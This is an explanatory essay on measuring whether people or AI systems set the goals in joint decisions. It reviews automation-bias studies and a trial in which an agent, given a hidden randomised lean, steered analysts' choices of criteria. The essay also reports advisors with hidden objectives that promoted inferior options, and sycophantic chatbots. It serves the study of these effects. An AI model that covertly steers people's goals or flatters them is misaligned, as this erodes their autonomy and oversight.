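# Which partner sets the goals when people and AI systems decide together

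## What would show which partner sets the goals?

People now make many decisions together with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, programs that learn patterns from data and then advise, rank, draft or act. For example, a manager at a technology company has 250 applicants for a junior job and time to interview five or six. She runs the résumés through an AI filter, reads the short list, perhaps changes a setting and runs the filter again, and then sends out invitations. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss this case in *Autonomy by Design* because the manager cares about treating every candidate fairly, but filters of this kind have a record of making human biases worse, so she may act against her own values without noticing.

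It is hard to say who chose the five. The manager picked them from a list that the filter compiled using settings she had partly chosen. When the outputs of a person and a machine feed into each other this closely, the two form a *coupled system* and make the decision jointly. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) uses nearly the same phrase but goes further by treating the AI as part of the user's own mind. A decision can be joint even if the AI is not part of the user's mind. One partner can also dominate a joint decision, and identifying which one takes some care.

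### Aims, criteria and means

The *final aim* of a decision is its ultimate purpose, which here might be to fairly choose a capable new colleague. A *criterion* is the measure someone uses to judge success at that aim, such as performance in the first year or growth over five years. The *means* are the steps taken to meet the criterion, such as extracting the text of each résumé, scoring it, and sorting the scores.

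The criteria for success matter more than they seem to. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a trial in which analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They could measure its success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Both measures are reasonable, but a programme could pass on one and fail on the other, for instance if farmers harvested a little more but paid a lot more for fertiliser.

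People usually tell an AI system what to do without specifying the criterion for doing it well. "Find me the five best applicants" does not specify best at what. Sometimes people leave the criterion out because they are in a hurry, but they also struggle to put their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) presents this as a new form of the principal-agent problem, which economists study when one party acts on another's behalf. With an AI agent, things can go wrong simply because the principal cannot fully articulate what she wants, whereas the usual worry is that the agent has interests of its own. The study compares two remedies for choices under risk, giving one agent a written prompt and another a record of 13 past choices. A prompt can in principle be as precise as its writer likes, if the writer knows what to put in it, while a short list of past choices is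 consistent with many different preferences.

When the person leaves a choice open, something else settles it, often the machine's *lean*, meaning the option it favours when more than one is defensible. A machine can have a lean without wanting anything. For example, a filter has a lean if it ranks first-year performers at the top unless told otherwise.

### Authority, reliance and changed wants

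The manager has *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. Economists who model organisations separate the two because a boss may approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes.

*Deference* means adopting the machine's answer or preference in place of one's own. It can be sensible, as when someone trusts a calculator. *Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount evidence against it; Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in the *International AI Safety Report*. *Cognitive offloading* is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants caused by dealing with a system. If the manager came to look for the traits that her filter scores highly even when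 she was not using it, her preferences would have shifted.

Researchers can measure automation bias by counting how often people accept a wrong answer. That method fails for criteria such as yield per hectare and yield per dollar, because neither is wrong. Showing influence over the choice of criteria requires other evidence.

### Changing one preference at a time

To find out which partner sets the goals, we can change one partner's preference, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. Political scientists have used this idea for decades. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. William Riker set out the formal version in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), where the amount of A's power is the probability that B acts if A does something, minus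 the probability that B acts if A does not do it.

For a joint choice between options A and B, the machine's influence is

P(choose A | machine leans A) − P(choose A | machine leans B)

where the vertical bar reads "given that". A value of 0 means the outcome is equally likely to be A whichever way the machine leans. A value of 1 means the outcome always follows the lean, and a negative value means people react against it. The person's influence has the same form:

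P(choose A | person prefers A) − P(choose A | person prefers B)

A coin flip should set the lean, so that the two groups of cases differ, on average, only in the lean. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a trial of this kind with professional analysts. They call the machine's difference between the two groups the flip rate.

An experimenter can randomly assign an AI system's goals by editing its instructions, but can't randomly assign what a manager values. The experimenter can tell her to pursue a particular criterion, or pay her according to it, though this may not work like a real preference. Asking managers what they prefer gives weaker evidence, because those who prefer one criterion may differ from the others in experience or in many other ways. Experimenters who do ask should do so before the AI system is involved. If her preferences shift while she works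 with it, the outcome will match what she now wants, and she will appear to have influenced the decision even if the system changed her mind.

Comparing two AI systems that lean in opposite directions also shows how far the outcome moves, but not what people would have chosen by themselves. A neutral system provides that baseline. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues that used this comparison. Participants rated their options before and after talking to a neutral advisor, one with a hidden objective of promoting an inferior option, or one with the same objective and a set of influence tactics. The hidden objective raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by a factor of roughly five to eight.

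### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 managers each shortlist from the same pool of applicants. Option A is to rank by expected first-year performance, and option B is to rank by expected growth over five years. The experimenter briefs half the managers to want A and half to want B, and a coin flip decides whether each manager's filter leans toward A or B. That gives four groups of 50, and the table shows how many in each group ended up with A.

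| | Filter leans A | Filter leans B |
|---|---|---|
| Manager wants A | 47 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Manager wants B | 35 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

When the filter leaned toward A, 82 of 100 managers chose A, compared with 24 of 100 when it leaned toward B. The filter's influence is therefore 0.82 − 0.24 = 0.58. Of the 100 managers who wanted A, 67 chose A, compared with 39 of the 100 who wanted B, so the manager's influence is 0.67 − 0.39 = 0.28. The filter's influence on this choice is about twice the manager's.

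The same data look more dramatic when reported as how often managers went with the filter, which was 158 times out of 200, or 79%. But a manager who ignored the filter would still match its randomly assigned lean half the time. With equal groups, the share who follow the lean is one half plus half the influence, so an influence of 0.58 gives 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.79. Readers of a "followed the AI" percentage therefore need to know whether its floor is 0% or 50%.

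Of the 100 managers whose filter happened to share their preference, 93 got what they wanted, and most would presumably say that they were in charge. But we can't tell from their satisfaction who decides. When we subtract the person's influence from the machine's, the agreeing groups cancel out. The remaining 0.30 comes entirely from the 100 disputed cases, where the outcome matched the filter's preference 65 times and the manager's 35 times.

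According to *power and luck* (2012), the political theorist Brian Barry used *luck* to mean the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* to mean how much trying increases that probability. When the filter leaned towards A, managers who wanted A got it 94% of the time, but managers who wanted B still ended up with A 70% of the time. Roughly speaking, 70 of those 94 points were luck and 24 were decisiveness.

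Measures of how closely a person and a machine agree cannot show which one sets the goals. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of a coupling by the mutual information between human and AI decisions, which is how much knowing one series of choices reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether the machine copies the user or the user copies the machine.

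A person and an AI advisor can also agree on a decision for different reasons, so they may well disagree on the next case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used eight everyday dilemmas and built three advisors from each participant's own values. The first matched both the decision those values favour and the reasons behind it, the second matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons.

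### Where the test can mislead

It isn't a problem for the machine to have a large influence on a choice about means rather than goals. If A and B had been two ways of reading dates off a résumé, the filter would have determined the choice every time and its influence would have been 1, but the manager would have been right not to care. Buijsman and colleagues grant that losing some of the ability to write code alone may not harm programmers who produce better code with an assistant, and that dependence in one task often leaves people freer to pursue their higher-level goals.

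So a score means little unless we know whether the experimenter varied an aim, a criterion or a step. These are not always easy to tell apart. For example, a cut-off of three years' experience does much to define a good applicant, even though it looks like a step in the procedure. A rough check is whether the person, with her aim held fixed, would care which option she got.

Good reasons are a harder problem for the score. A manager who considers the case for five-year growth and is persuaded moves the score exactly as much as one who clicks "accept" without thinking. The coin flip helps a little. If the machine would have argued just as well for the other option, and the persuaded manager would have agreed to that too, her choice depended on the coin, however good the argument was. Even so, people often change their minds after talking to colleagues, and we don't usually conclude that the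 colleagues made the decision.

*Reflective endorsement*, a person's approval of an influence once they know of it and have thought it over, would distinguish the two managers. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change of values is a person's own only if she could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. The formula alone cannot detect this endorsement, but an experimenter could test for it by revealing the lean afterwards, presenting the best case for the other option, and counting who switches.

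### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to reach them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, and winning the lottery doesn't show control either. The paper calls whoever sets a goal the entity and whatever reaches it the system. With a thermostat, the entity is the person who picks 20 degrees, and the system is the device that keeps the room there. The entity must also be able to change its goals when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.

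The randomised test measures only who sets the goal, not whether it is achieved. A manager could have an influence of 1 over the criterion and still hire badly because the filter is poor at predicting performance of any kind. The test also measures her influence at only one point in time. To test whether she can change the goal, an experimenter would have her switch from A to B halfway through and check whether the next list reflects the change.

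The formulas fit well with Chin and colleagues' claim that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since both influences can be near zero. Both would be near zero if head office had fixed the criterion for everyone. The company might then fully control its hiring while the manager had no such control, which is why Chin and colleagues say that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

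Their definition is less helpful for preference shift because it sets no condition on where a goal came from. They count it as a loss when recommender systems, the software that chooses which items to show a user, radicalise people and so replace productive goals with unproductive ones. But Bengio and colleagues address the source of goals directly by defining autonomy as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. If a machine had reshaped someone's wants, that person could set goals and reach them every time and still fall short of autonomy in this sense.

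### Two rival answers

On one view, the person sets the goals and the machine carries them out. The AI company Anthropic reports a clear division of labour between Claude Code, its agent for writing software, and the people who use it: people decide what to build, and the agent decides how. It also finds that people who know the subject area succeed more often and recover more easily from misunderstandings, which we would expect if the person's contribution still matters. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly describe a good partnership as one in which people set goals and make value judgements while the machine recognises patterns at large scale. There are good reasons for this view, since people have always left the "how" to staff and tools, and they can rewrite an instruction whenever they dislike the result.

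On the other view, the person approves the work but the AI system sets its direction. Deciding what to do is cleanly separate from deciding how to do it only when the criterion for success is fixed. If an agent has to find out whether a farm programme works and chooses the measure of success itself, it has decided part of the "what". Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) opens by questioning the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still decide what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. In a separate post on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises the possibility that AI's distinctive analytical choices could influence what whole societies believe about themselves. Unlike one analyst's odd choice of measure, a bias in a widely used model pushes thousands of studies in the same direction.

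If the person directs, the machine should have a large influence on means and almost none on criteria and aims. If the machine steers, it should have a large influence on criteria, and more than the person has, even though every result has a human name on it. Both views could be right about different kinds of work. It is easiest to start with tasks that have a correct answer, because anyone can then see when a person has followed the machine against the evidence.

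## How often do professionals follow a machine that is wrong?

Doctors, nurses and graders sometimes accept wrong suggestions from machines, even on questions they could have answered correctly alone. Published rates range from about 7% to 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how often they made the machine err.

### Errors of commission and omission

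Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people work with computers that monitor an aircraft and recommend actions. They worried that pilots would use the computer's output as a shortcut and stop checking their other instruments.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, uses a distinction that came out of this work. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output without checking it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot drifts off altitude and no alarm sounds. Most recent experiments with AI measure errors of commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong suggestion and count how many people accept it.

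One explanation for both errors is that checking a machine takes effort, which usually turns out to be unnecessary if the machine is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on attention in a 2010 review. People with several things to watch move their attention away from whatever the machine is covering, and may even look at the relevant instrument without taking in what it shows.

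These accounts suggest different remedies. If people are saving effort, higher stakes or a stern warning should make them check more. A warning will do much less for someone who already has too much to watch, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, even in experts. But divided attention can't fully explain over-reliance, because it also happens when people have only one task. Rosbach and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that the machine's output can be hard to verify.

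### Planted errors in medical cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training helps. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

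Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The 14-point gap probably understates the effect of a bad recommendation. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The comparison also includes people who never looked at the advice, since about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

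On the other hand, the trial had no control group without access to ChatGPT, so it compares bad advice with good advice. Some physicians who were given a wrong recommendation may have ignored it and then failed a hard case on their own, which would widen the gap between the groups even though they hadn't deferred to ChatGPT. The trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians, and researchers have since tried nudging physicians instead.

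In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted exactly half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones. They reported less trust in the wrong advice, so some of them seem to have accepted it despite having doubts.

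The 50% figure needs careful interpretation because most of the participants were nurses, the researchers did not verify anyone's credentials, and the study was not designed to test who could diagnose these patients unaided. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis because she doesn't know the right one is not setting aside her own judgement to follow the machine.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced group and 25% for the middle group. Even the most experienced group fell to about 45%, a drop of more than 35 points.

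This comparison has the same weakness as the Pakistani trial, because correct suggestions presumably raised the 80% above what the radiologists would have scored alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this literature and treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals for further research. It also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, an error of omission.

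### Correct judgements overturned

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate, without AI help, the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, the same experts estimated the same images again with an AI prediction in view. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right the first time adopted a wrong answer from the AI. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates between 6% and 11%.

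This is the clearest measure of deference to a wrong machine among these studies, but estimating tumour cells by eye is imprecise, so some experts would have changed a correct answer the second time even without AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so the number who would have done so is unknown.

The same data show how far the AI pulled each estimate. Researchers usually express this as the *weight of advice*:

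(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI predicts 60%, and she settles on 50%, her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average. They also cite a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI, in which the average weight was 0.54. In their own statistical model, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's first judgement did.

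A weight near a half would make sense if expert and AI were about equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, because averaging would cancel some of the errors. The AI did improve the experts' performance overall. But someone who gives every prediction the same weight will move just as far toward a bad one as toward a good one.

Half of the images came with a time limit. The attention and effort accounts both predict that people defer more when hurried, and the experts did rely more on the AI when time was short. They did not overturn correct judgements more often, but when they went wrong, their answers were further from the truth. Less experienced experts relied more on the AI, as did those who had been less confident when working alone.

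### Does it matter that the advice comes from AI?

People also defer to other people, so some of this may have little to do with machines. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated deference to AI from deference to people by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. They randomly labelled the score as human or AI and randomly made it too harsh or too lenient, then measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating.

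When the score was too harsh, the error that remained after the experts' corrections was 22% larger if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. A statistical analysis of the experts' answers suggests that they thought a harsh AI was more capable, and that this and related beliefs account for over half of the effect. An appeal to a human grader would therefore help a student less if the wrong mark came from software than if a person had given the same mark to the same essay.

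Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether professionals learn from experience that a system is unreliable. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictional patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

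The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled sensitive and to 56% of the others. This was reasonable at first, because the label was their only information. But after 60 patients, they still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

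In practice, doctors can look up trials and ask colleagues, which these physicians couldn't do. Still, an AI label affected which treatments they gave, and therefore what evidence they had for judging the label. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study learned after each case whether the advice had been right. Their trust in the AI declined only slightly over the 21 cases, and in one of the two sets of cases it did not decline at all.

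### Why the rates depend on how often the machine errs

An expert who follows a machine gives up a correct judgement only when the machine is wrong. If the machine rarely errs, this rarely happens, however willing she is to defer.

In this invented example, a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, each with a yes-or-no answer, and alone she would get 800 right. Her mistakes are independent of the machine's. When they disagree, she follows the machine half the time. The table shows the results for machines of different quality.

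| Machine's accuracy | Correct judgements overturned | Wrong judgements corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8 | 98 | 89% |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| 60% | 160 | 60 | 70% |

She behaves identically in all three rows, yet the share of scans on which she gives up a correct judgement to follow the machine ranges from under 1% to 16%. The 7% figure in pathology therefore depends on both the experts and the particular AI they used. To compare studies, we need to know how often people followed the machine in cases where they were right and it was wrong. In this example, that share is a half in every row.

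The middle row shows how deference can do harm even when accuracy rises. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the radiologist reads 850 scans correctly instead of 800, but she also gets 40 wrong that she would have got right alone. Those 40 patients are worse off because of the machine, which can't be seen from her average accuracy.

Something like this probably happens in real screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography with 105,934 women. Readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the scan-reading workload fell by 44%. They must also have followed the AI in some cases where it was wrong. But a hospital that rejected the system for that reason would miss more cancers.

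People can also make worse decisions by rejecting advice that is right. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the advice was wrong more than half the time, and participants made the right call in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything. They accepted 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and they had accepted its advice at the same rates, they would have made the right call about 82% of the time, compared with 95% if they had accepted everything. At those rates, their scrutiny helps only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time.

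People would probably accept more advice from a machine they had learned to trust, including more of its rare mistakes. That makes it hard to extrapolate from experiments in which half the advice is wrong to hospitals where nearly all of it is right. AI systems have also improved a great deal since ChatGPT-4o. Today's doctors meet fewer errors but get less practice in spotting them, and these studies didn't measure which effect is bigger.

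### People who distrust AI still follow it

The best-known evidence against over-reliance is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015 and found it even when the algorithm outperformed human forecasters. Stephan Dreiseitl and Michael Binder reported in 2005 that dermatologists assessing skin lesions changed their minds in only about a quarter of the cases where a decision system disagreed with them.

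Surveys of the public have found similar results. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) reports that 3,600 Americans, asked to imagine getting stock market advice, were generally less likely to follow it if AI was involved. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that found a strong "human superiority effect".

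But what people say about AI is a poor guide to how they use its advice. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* tested whether a preference for human advisors affects how much people use advice, in two investment experiments with 716 people. Musso (2023) had already concluded that such preferences "barely matter", although people with strong preferences did take more advice from the advisor they preferred. Similarly, among the physicians who treated fictional patients, neither attitudes to AI nor views of its reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

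*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) proposes a model that could reconcile these results. In it, a person first decides whether to consider the advice and then how much weight to give it. Beliefs about whether people or machines are better at the task matter mainly in the first decision. Once people consider the advice, they treat it much the same whether it came from a person or a machine. Aversion to AI advice would then protect people who can refuse to consult an AI, but would do much less for a radiologist whose screen already shows the machine's assessment.

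In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered them by almost 30. The share of correct choices therefore differed by about 50 points depending on which fund the chatbot promoted, which makes its influence roughly 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. Human advisors who were paid to persuade had significantly less effect. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not reduce its influence.

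The participants were members of the public choosing between funds, and professional investors would presumably be harder to mislead. Still, the disclosure result gives less reason to hope that people will discount a machine's advice once they know whose interests it serves.

### Is the pair better than its better half?

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever partner was better by itself. If each partner had caught the other's mistakes, the two together should have beaten either one alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

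The hypothetical radiologist is 80% accurate alone and 85% accurate with the help of a machine that is 90% accurate. She does worse than the machine because she follows it in only half of their disagreements and can't tell in which ones it is right.

Newer evidence fits this, at least for open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. Access to a strong model barely helped these physicians, the reverse of what happened in Pakistan. In the same review, AI support clearly improved performance on narrow visual tasks. For example, it raised the share of colonoscopy patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

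Keeping a person in charge doesn't always reduce accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a human banker had the final say over AI-generated investment advice, and the quality of the advice did not decline. The banker may have overridden the AI wisely, or she may have rarely overridden it. Both are equally good for the customer, but the banker had much real authority over the advice only in the first case.

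Vinas and colleagues point out that good results for people working with AI usually come from studies in which the AI has a low error rate. Such results show that the pair does well under normal conditions, but not whether the person would notice if the machine started to fail, which is usually why the person is there.

### A shared aim and an answer key

In almost all of these experiments, the machine is supposed to help the person reach a goal they already have. The physician wants the right diagnosis, and the researchers know what it is. When a pathologist abandons a correct estimate for the system's wrong one, the system has changed her belief about a fact she needs, but her goal is the same. She would want to correct the mistake if someone showed it to her.

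These studies are therefore good evidence about who controls the facts and the means. They can't show whose criterion governs a decision, because the researchers chose the criterion when they wrote the answer key. Mammography also depends on such a criterion. Radiologists who call back more women for further tests will find more cancers but also alarm more healthy women, and how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found is a question of values. In the Swedish trial, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from calling back more healthy women. If they had, no one could have judged from a count of errors whether the extra detections justified the false alarms.

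*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised investment advice, calls a decision *preference-sensitive* when several options are defensible and the best one depends on how a person weighs the benefits and risks. For such decisions, a person can move toward the AI's recommendation without choosing better, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

Giving to charity is a decision of this sort. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Donations did not differ between the three groups. Perhaps people hold their own values more firmly than their factual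 judgements. But the averages would also stay the same if the chatbot had talked some people into giving more and others into giving less, or had simply agreed with whatever each person already wanted. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to decide in advance which way the advisor leans.

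## Whose preference decides when there is no right answer?

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin used a coin flip to determine which option an AI agent would favour. The professional data analysts working with the agent chose that option 86% of the time. A month later, a donation experiment found no clear change in how much people gave after talking to an AI. Differences between the two experiments help explain when an AI's preference decides a question of values.

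### A client that did not define productivity

The analysts worked for an invented client, the Greenfields farming cooperative. Greenfields runs a voluntary advisory service for its members, and about 40% of them have enrolled, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account of the trial. The board must either extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. It wants the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% but has not defined productivity.

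Each analyst received data on the farms and had to report an estimate of the gain, the uncertainty around it, and a recommendation. Farmers had decided for themselves whether to enrol, so those who did may have been better farmers to begin with. The analyst had to make four choices to produce an estimate from the data. This table uses invented percentages to show how each choice could decide whether the service meets the board's target.

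| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare: 5% | Yield per dollar of operating costs: 1% |
| Method of comparison | Enrolled farms against similar farms today: 8% | Change on enrolled farms against change on other farms: 2% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only: 6% | All members: 2.4% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally: 5.9% | Farms count in proportion to what they produce: 2.4% |

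In the first row, yields rise by 5% but costs rise by 4%, so farmers get about 1% more crop per dollar spent. In the second, enrolled farms are 8% ahead of similar farms today but were already 6% ahead before they joined. In the third, the 40% of members who enrolled gain 6%, and the rest would gain nothing. In the last, small farms gain 8% and large ones 1%, and the small farms make up 70% of the membership but grow 20% of the crop. 新智元 reports that each choice moved the estimate by several percentage points in the real trial.

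The choice of comparison method is mainly about means rather than goals, because both methods estimate the same quantity. An analyst chooses the one whose assumptions are more believable. Comparing farms today assumes that she has adjusted for every relevant difference between them. Comparing changes over time, which statisticians call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace.

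The other three choices partly determine what the cooperative is trying to achieve, so the board cannot settle them with data alone. For example, counting every farm equally favours a service that helps many smallholders, while weighting farms by production favours one that increases the total harvest.

### How the coin flip worked

Fifty analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour. All had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Around 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, though just under a third had worked professionally in analysis for two years or less, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

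A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to take, but required it to argue honestly, not falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the agent had been assigned a side.

After the four analytical choices, analysts made a fifth decision, whether to recommend that the board roll out the service, discontinue it, or take the middle course of a one-year pilot. Here too, the coin determined which way the agent leaned, either toward rolling out or toward discontinuing.

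### From 86% to 72 points

The 86% has a floor of 50%, since it counts matches with a coin flip. If 86% of analysts follow the agent whichever way it leans, then 86% choose option A when it leans toward A, and 14% choose A when it leans toward B. The agent's influence is the difference:

0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

Herdagdelen and colleagues report this as a 72-point effect for the four analytical choices (p < 0.001). If nobody chose an option just to spite the agent, 72% of the choices would have come out the other way had the coin landed differently. The remaining 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those happened to match the coin, so 86% matched in total.

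That leaves little room for the analysts' own preferences. If equal numbers of them had preferred each option, those preferences could have had an influence of at most 0.28 on the same scale, because the two influences cannot add up to more than 1 in such a design.

The 72 points are an average over four choices, one of which, the method, was mainly about means. Even if the lean had determined the method every time, the other three choices would have to average (4 × 72 − 100) / 3, or about 63 points, so the agent had a large influence on the criteria as well.

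Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them. They were 53 points less likely to switch when it agreed, which implies that they did so in only about 7% of those cases. This result rests on far fewer cases than the 72-point difference, since analysts had usually not taken a position before the agent spoke. Still, the analysts who committed early presumably had the firmest views.

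### How a vague goal lets the machine choose the criterion

Most of the analysts seem to have had no view of their own. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and KIberblick reports that the researchers think many analysts had not yet formed one. On 39%, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

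KIberblick compares this to *anchoring*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The first number someone mentions in a discussion pulls later estimates toward it, and people adjust the proposal without looking for a different one. But the agent's proposal came with reasons, unlike a bare number.

The agent could influence the result because the board's goal was vague. The board asked whether productivity had risen, but someone has to choose between yield per hectare and yield per dollar before anyone can calculate a gain. If the board does not choose, the analyst has to, and if she has no view, the agent's preference decides without anyone being overruled. The analyst answered the board's question, but in most cases a coin toss had determined what "productivity" meant.

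This can still happen under the division of labour that Anthropic describes, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. A measure of productivity can look like a technical detail to the analyst, especially when the agent presents it along with the code.

Analysts at a real cooperative could ask the board what it wanted, but the board in this trial was fictional, so the trial may exaggerate how often an agent settles a preference the client hasn't stated. But clients often don't know which measure they want until someone shows them two that give different results, and an analyst who has only heard the case for yield per dollar may not realise there is a question to ask.

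### Small choices and the final recommendation

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a much smaller effect of 17 points (p = 0.069). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the lean had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. With so few analysts, the result is compatible with both no effect and an effect of 30 points or more.

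Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. For example, an analyst might find a gain of 1% and still recommend rolling out the service. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was again too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = 0.110).

The lean may have had less effect here because the criterion was clearer. By this stage the analyst had an estimate, and the board had said how large it needed to be, which left less for the agent to settle. But the recommendation was also the most conspicuous decision and offered a compromise, and either could have weakened the agent's influence.

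The 17 points also exclude any influence the agent had through the estimate. If the agent had already persuaded an analyst to make choices that pushed the estimate above 4%, the board's own rule would favour rolling out the service, whatever the agent argued at the end.

The researchers looked for this indirect effect in an exploratory analysis, which was not among their registered tests. The leans on the four analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

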